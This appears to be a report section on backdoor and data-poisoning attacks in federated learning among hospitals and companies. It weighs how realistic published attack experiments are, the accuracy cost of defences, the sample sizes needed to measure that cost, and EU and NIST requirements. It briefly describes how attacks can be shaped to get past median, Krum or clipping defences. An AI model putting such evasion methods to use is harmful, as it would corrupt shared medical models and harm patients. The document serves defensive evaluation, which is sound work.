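Unrealistic experiments can also exaggerate the danger. Chen and colleagues, who compared the fourteen federated learning platforms, tested six backdoor attacks without any defence. In their practical setting, the server picked ten of 100 parties at random each round, and between 1% and 10% of the parties were malicious. The parties also differed in their data, computing power and connections.

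Several attacks succeeded almost everywhere under idealised conditions. Several still worked well on images and text under practical conditions, but results on tabular data varied. On Texas100, a dataset of hospital records, one attack remained effective but three others were much less successful. On shopping records, one attack succeeded when a particular share of the parties was malicious, but ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which the parties would probably notice. Chen and colleagues recommend averaging the attack success rate over the last tenth of training and reporting how much it varies, because success in the final round may be luck.

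Their results are more reassuring for phones than for hospitals. They calculate that an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 parties for at least four of the ten chosen to be malicious in nearly every round. Khan and colleagues found that their attack had no effect on plain averaging among about 300,000 users of a programming website when fewer than 2% were malicious. In a group of ten hospitals, every hospital normally takes part in every round, so even one attacker supplies 10% of the updates, well above that 2%.

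### What organisations worry about

Poisoning doesn't seem to be what holds joint training back. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who work on joint training among organisations, 11 of whom described systems already in use. It compares the interviews with the 200 most cited papers on the subject across twelve challenges, none of which is poisoning. The papers concentrate on technical problems such as communication and differences in data, while the interviewees talked more about whether organisations had heard of federated learning, who would provide the platform, and what privacy law allows.

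All the interviewees said their projects operated under legal contracts, which set rules for the data, the training and the use of the model, with penalties for breaking them. The groups also relied on a coordinator whom every party trusted. Kuo and colleagues note that contracts add no technical protection, although they let the other parties retaliate in court. A contract may deter a hospital that expects to be caught, but it can't deter an outsider who has broken into the hospital's systems, and it is of little use against a backdoor that nobody finds.

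The interviews also suggest why it is hard to persuade organisations to adopt defences. Organisations often wanted the joint model to match one trained on pooled data, even when the law prevented them from training a pooled model for comparison. A defence that lowers accuracy makes that goal harder to reach, and organisations can't see its benefit until someone attacks.

Realistic tests are also difficult because organisations may withhold their data until they have decided to join. One team building a fraud-detection prototype had to use published industry fraud rates because its partner company wouldn't disclose its own. Such a prototype can show that the software works, but it provides little evidence of how much accuracy the real parties would lose by using a defence.

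### A test that the parties could run

The group would train one local model per hospital and five kinds of joint model, then compare their accuracy on each hospital's clean test records.

| Joint model | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no attack | Local model | Gain from joining |
| Defended, no attack | Undefended, no attack | Defence cost |
| Undefended, attacked | Undefended, no attack | Total harm without a defence |
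| Undefended, attacker's data left out | Undefended, no attack | Loss of the attacker's honest data |
| Defended, attacked | Undefended, attacked | Harm that the defence averts |

The run without the attacker's data follows Malkani's hospital experiments, and it shows how much of the harm no defence could prevent.

The comparison assumes that nobody has poisoned the records used for the runs without an attack. The group can't be sure of that, but it can reduce the risk by using older records whose diagnoses later tests have confirmed. In federated learning, each hospital measures accuracy on its own records, so a dishonest one could report that the defended model works badly and persuade the others to drop the defence. Trusted hardware could run the test code and sign the results, but a hospital could still supply false test records. The group should check whether its decision would change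 if it ignored any one hospital's results.

The main test should keep each hospital's own records together, since artificial splits mostly change label proportions. But the real division gives only one level of heterogeneity. The group can create lower levels by pooling a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the records and redistributing them at random, so that each hospital keeps its original number of records. At 100%, the hospitals' data are alike, so differences between them can't explain any accuracy still lost with the defence. The group can create higher levels by dropping records so that diabetes rates differ more between hospitals.

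The reshuffling needs a new undefended model for comparison at every step. If records can't leave the hospitals, the group could reshuffle public data instead.

Each attack should target a weakness of the defence being tested. The attacker should change labels without changing its mix of patients to test party-independent training, imitate an unusual honest hospital to test a median or Krum, and spread a backdoor over many small updates to test clipping. The group should also limit the attacks to what its members can do, so pooled training doesn't need a test with arbitrary updates.

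Each hospital should take a turn as the attacker, because the same defence can withstand an attack from a small hospital but fail against one from the largest. The group should fix the defence's settings before it runs the attacks, because otherwise it will choose settings that suit the attacks it tried.

The results should include each hospital's accuracy, the lowest accuracy, and the average. For backdoors and contamination, the group also needs the attack success rate.

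### How many records a hospital needs

Measuring a small loss at one hospital takes a surprisingly large number of records. The most efficient method is to test the defended and undefended models on the same patients. Patients for whom both models are right, or both wrong, don't affect the difference in accuracy. Let $q$ be the share of patients for whom exactly one model is right, and $d$ the true loss of accuracy. The number of test records needed is then about

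$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q}+0.84\sqrt{q-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2} \;\approx\; \frac{7.84\,q}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

| Exactly one model right ($q$) | Records needed to detect a one-point loss | Smallest loss 1,000 records can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 | 1.3 points |
| 5% | 3,900 | 2.0 points |
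| 10% | 7,800 | 2.8 points |
| 20% | 15,700 | 4.0 points |

A thousand records are enough to detect a one-point loss in accuracy only if $q$ is below about 1.3%. That is unlikely for neural networks, because two networks trained in the same way from different random starting values often disagree on several percent of inputs. If each model were tested on different patients and accuracy were about 84%, the hospital would need about 21,000 patients per model to detect the same loss.

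The hospital should accept the defence only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the accuracy loss is below the largest loss it could tolerate. A finding of no significant loss isn't enough. With 1,000 records and $q = 10\%$, the standard error is one percentage point, so a measured loss of zero is consistent with anything from a gain of two points to a loss of two. If the limit is one point and the true loss is zero, 7,800 records give an 80% chance of meeting the requirement.

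Few hospitals in such a group could meet this standard. A hospital with 2,000 records could test on all of them by training several times and holding out a different part each time. At $q = 10\%$, it could detect an accuracy loss of about two points. All ten hospitals together could detect an average loss of about 0.6 points, so the group could estimate its average loss quite well while each hospital remained unsure of its own. Kuo and colleagues interviewed a researcher who described institutions with only dozens or low hundreds of records. With 200 records, the smallest detectable loss would be more than six points.

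Picking out the worst-off hospital can also make a harmless defence look unfair. If ten hospitals each test 1,000 patients at $q = 10\%$ and the defence harms none of them, the largest measured loss will still average about 1.5 points by chance. The group should repeat the test at that hospital with new patients before concluding that the defence is unfair to it.

Training is also random. If a hospital's accuracy has a standard deviation of one point between runs, the group needs about 16 runs with the defence and 16 without to detect a one-point difference, even with unlimited test records. Averaging each patient's result over the runs also helps with small test sets, because it reduces the disagreements caused by random starting values.

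Small hospitals can do better by testing the patients whom the defence is most likely to harm. Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients carry a gene variant that raises their risk of diabetes, and the defence stops the model from learning this link. If only carriers are affected, an overall accuracy loss of one percentage point is a loss of 20 points among carriers. If exactly one of the two models, trained with and without the defence, is right for 30% of carriers, the hospital needs to test only about 60 carriers to detect the loss, and it would find that many among 1,200 patients. However, the hospital must know in advance what makes its patients unusual.

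The hospital can also keep collecting evidence after it adopts the defence. It can run the undefended model without using its predictions, then check both models' predictions against confirmed diagnoses. At 2,000 new diagnoses a year, reaching 7,800 would take almost four years.

### What joint training gains in practice

Losing one point of accuracy may be trivial or may cancel the whole benefit of joining. The best-known commercial example of joint training is MELLODDY, a project in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained models to predict how chemical compounds behave. According to the project's own paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), every company improved on the models it had trained alone.

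The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports improvements of 4% and 2% in proximity to perfection, which expresses a gain as a share of the distance between the old score and a perfect one. The companies' own classification models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, so a 4% improvement adds only 0.008 to 0.016. A defence that lowered the same score by 0.006 would cancel about 40% to 75% of that gain.

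The review also reports that a measure of how often the models could make confident predictions rose by a median of 12%. Part of the benefit of joining was therefore more confident predictions for compounds that a company's own data covered poorly. A defence that suppresses rare patterns could reduce this benefit without changing average scores much.

*Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the companies in MELLODDY trained the main part of the network together, but each kept its own output layers. A group that needs a single common model therefore can't assume that it would gain as much as they did.

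The largest example in medicine is the Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative (FeTS), which trains models to outline brain tumours on scans. *OpenFL*, a paper on the software behind it, describes a federation of 71 clinical sites. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports that the joint model outlined the part of the tumour that surgeons target 33% better than a model trained on public data, and the whole tumour 23% better. These are large gains, but a hospital deciding whether to join would also want a comparison with a model trained on its own scans.

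In *Federated learning improves site performance in multicenter deep learning without data sharing*, Sarma, Harmon and colleagues (2021) compared a joint model with single-hospital models for prostate scans, and the joint model did better. But *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, from the FeTS challenge, notes that such models perform poorly at new hospitals with different scanners and patients, so good results at the participating hospitals don't guarantee good results elsewhere.

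Averages can also hide large differences in how much each party gains. On the vehicle data in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the common model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.3 points between sensors, compared with 2.5 for models trained on each sensor's data alone. On the Alzheimer's images, combining the common model's predictions with predictions from each party's most similar records lowered the average error but made predictions worse for 38% of the parties.

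FLamby, a 2022 collection of healthcare datasets, could also be used for this kind of test because it keeps records grouped by where they came from. New industrial projects could provide even better evidence. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes a pilot called FAITE, in which five companies are trying federated learning on biologic drugs such as antibodies. Their data come from different experiments and assays and are in different formats, so the pilot would be a good place to measure how much each company gains with and without a defence.

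### When a defence pays for itself

Suppose the defence costs $C$ points of accuracy whether or not anyone attacks, and saves $H$ points when somebody does. If $p$ is the probability of an attack on the model, the defence is worthwhile when

$$p\,H > C \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

An attack that adds 22 points of error for a tenth of patients adds 2.2 points overall. If a defence blocks it completely but lowers accuracy by 0.6 points, the loss in Hayes and Ohrimenko's occupation experiment, the break-even probability of an attack is $0.6/2.2$, or about 27%. If the group considers a targeted error ten times as bad as an ordinary one, the break-even probability is 2.7%.

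| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| The defence blocks only half of the harm | 55% |
| The defence costs 1.9 points | 86% |
| Targeted errors count ten times as much | 2.7% |
| Targeted errors and the defence's own errors both count ten times as much | 27% |

The wider confidence interval for the occupation experiment has an upper end of a 1.9-point drop in accuracy. The experiment therefore can't show whether the defence would be worthwhile, even if everyone agreed on the weights and the chance of an attack.

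The last row matters because a defence's errors may also harm a vulnerable group. If the defence causes doctors to miss diabetes in carriers of a rare gene variant, there is no obvious reason to give those errors less weight than errors an attacker causes.

Whether a defence against narrow backdoors is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how heavily targeted errors are weighted. A backdoor that causes errors in one patient in a thousand adds only 0.1 points of error. If all errors count equally, a defence that lowers accuracy by 0.6 points would not be worthwhile even if an attack were certain. It could be worthwhile only if each targeted error counted more than six times as much as an ordinary one.

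The probability $p$ covers the whole group and the whole period in which the hospitals use the model. If each of ten hospitals has an independent 3.1% chance of supplying poisoned data, either deliberately or because someone has broken in, the chance that at least one does is 27%. A chance of about 0.3% per hospital is enough to reach a break-even of 2.7%. Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities, so the group should check whether its decision would be the same across a plausible range of values.

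Each hospital should also do the calculation for its own accuracy. If the defence lowers the equally weighted average across nine hospitals by 0.6 points and the whole loss falls on one of them, that hospital loses 5.4 points, more than it would lose to the attack. It should keep its local model, ask for a personalised one or negotiate for a different defence.

The hospitals and representatives of their patients should set the weights, because the errors affect them. Security staff can estimate the chance of an attack, and developers can measure accuracy, but neither group can decide how many ordinary errors are acceptable to prevent one targeted error. Kuo and colleagues heard of a consortium in which an "inner circle" of more experienced members led decisions. If the largest hospitals choose the weights alone, they may accept a defence that reduces accuracy at the smallest. Before anyone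 sees the results, the group should agree on the weights and on the largest loss of accuracy that any member must accept.

### What the law and standards ask

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. As adopted in 2024, the Act counts systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many AI medical devices. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy.

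Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. These measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the article doesn't require any particular defence or set a maximum loss of accuracy. A provider could argue that strict contracts and checks on records are enough for a small group that faces little risk of attack, but it would need evidence for that. Article 10 also requires training data to reflect the setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A defence that removes the contributions of a hospital with unusual data could work against that aim.

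In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) calls for measuring accuracy on test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, and suggests reporting results separately for different parts of the data. It lists data poisoning as a common security concern and calls for organisations to evaluate and document security. NIST's 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning says that organisations will usually have to trade some desirable properties, such as accuracy and robustness, against one another. The framework leaves organisations to decide how much risk is acceptable, so the hospitals would have to choose and justify their own limit on lost accuracy.
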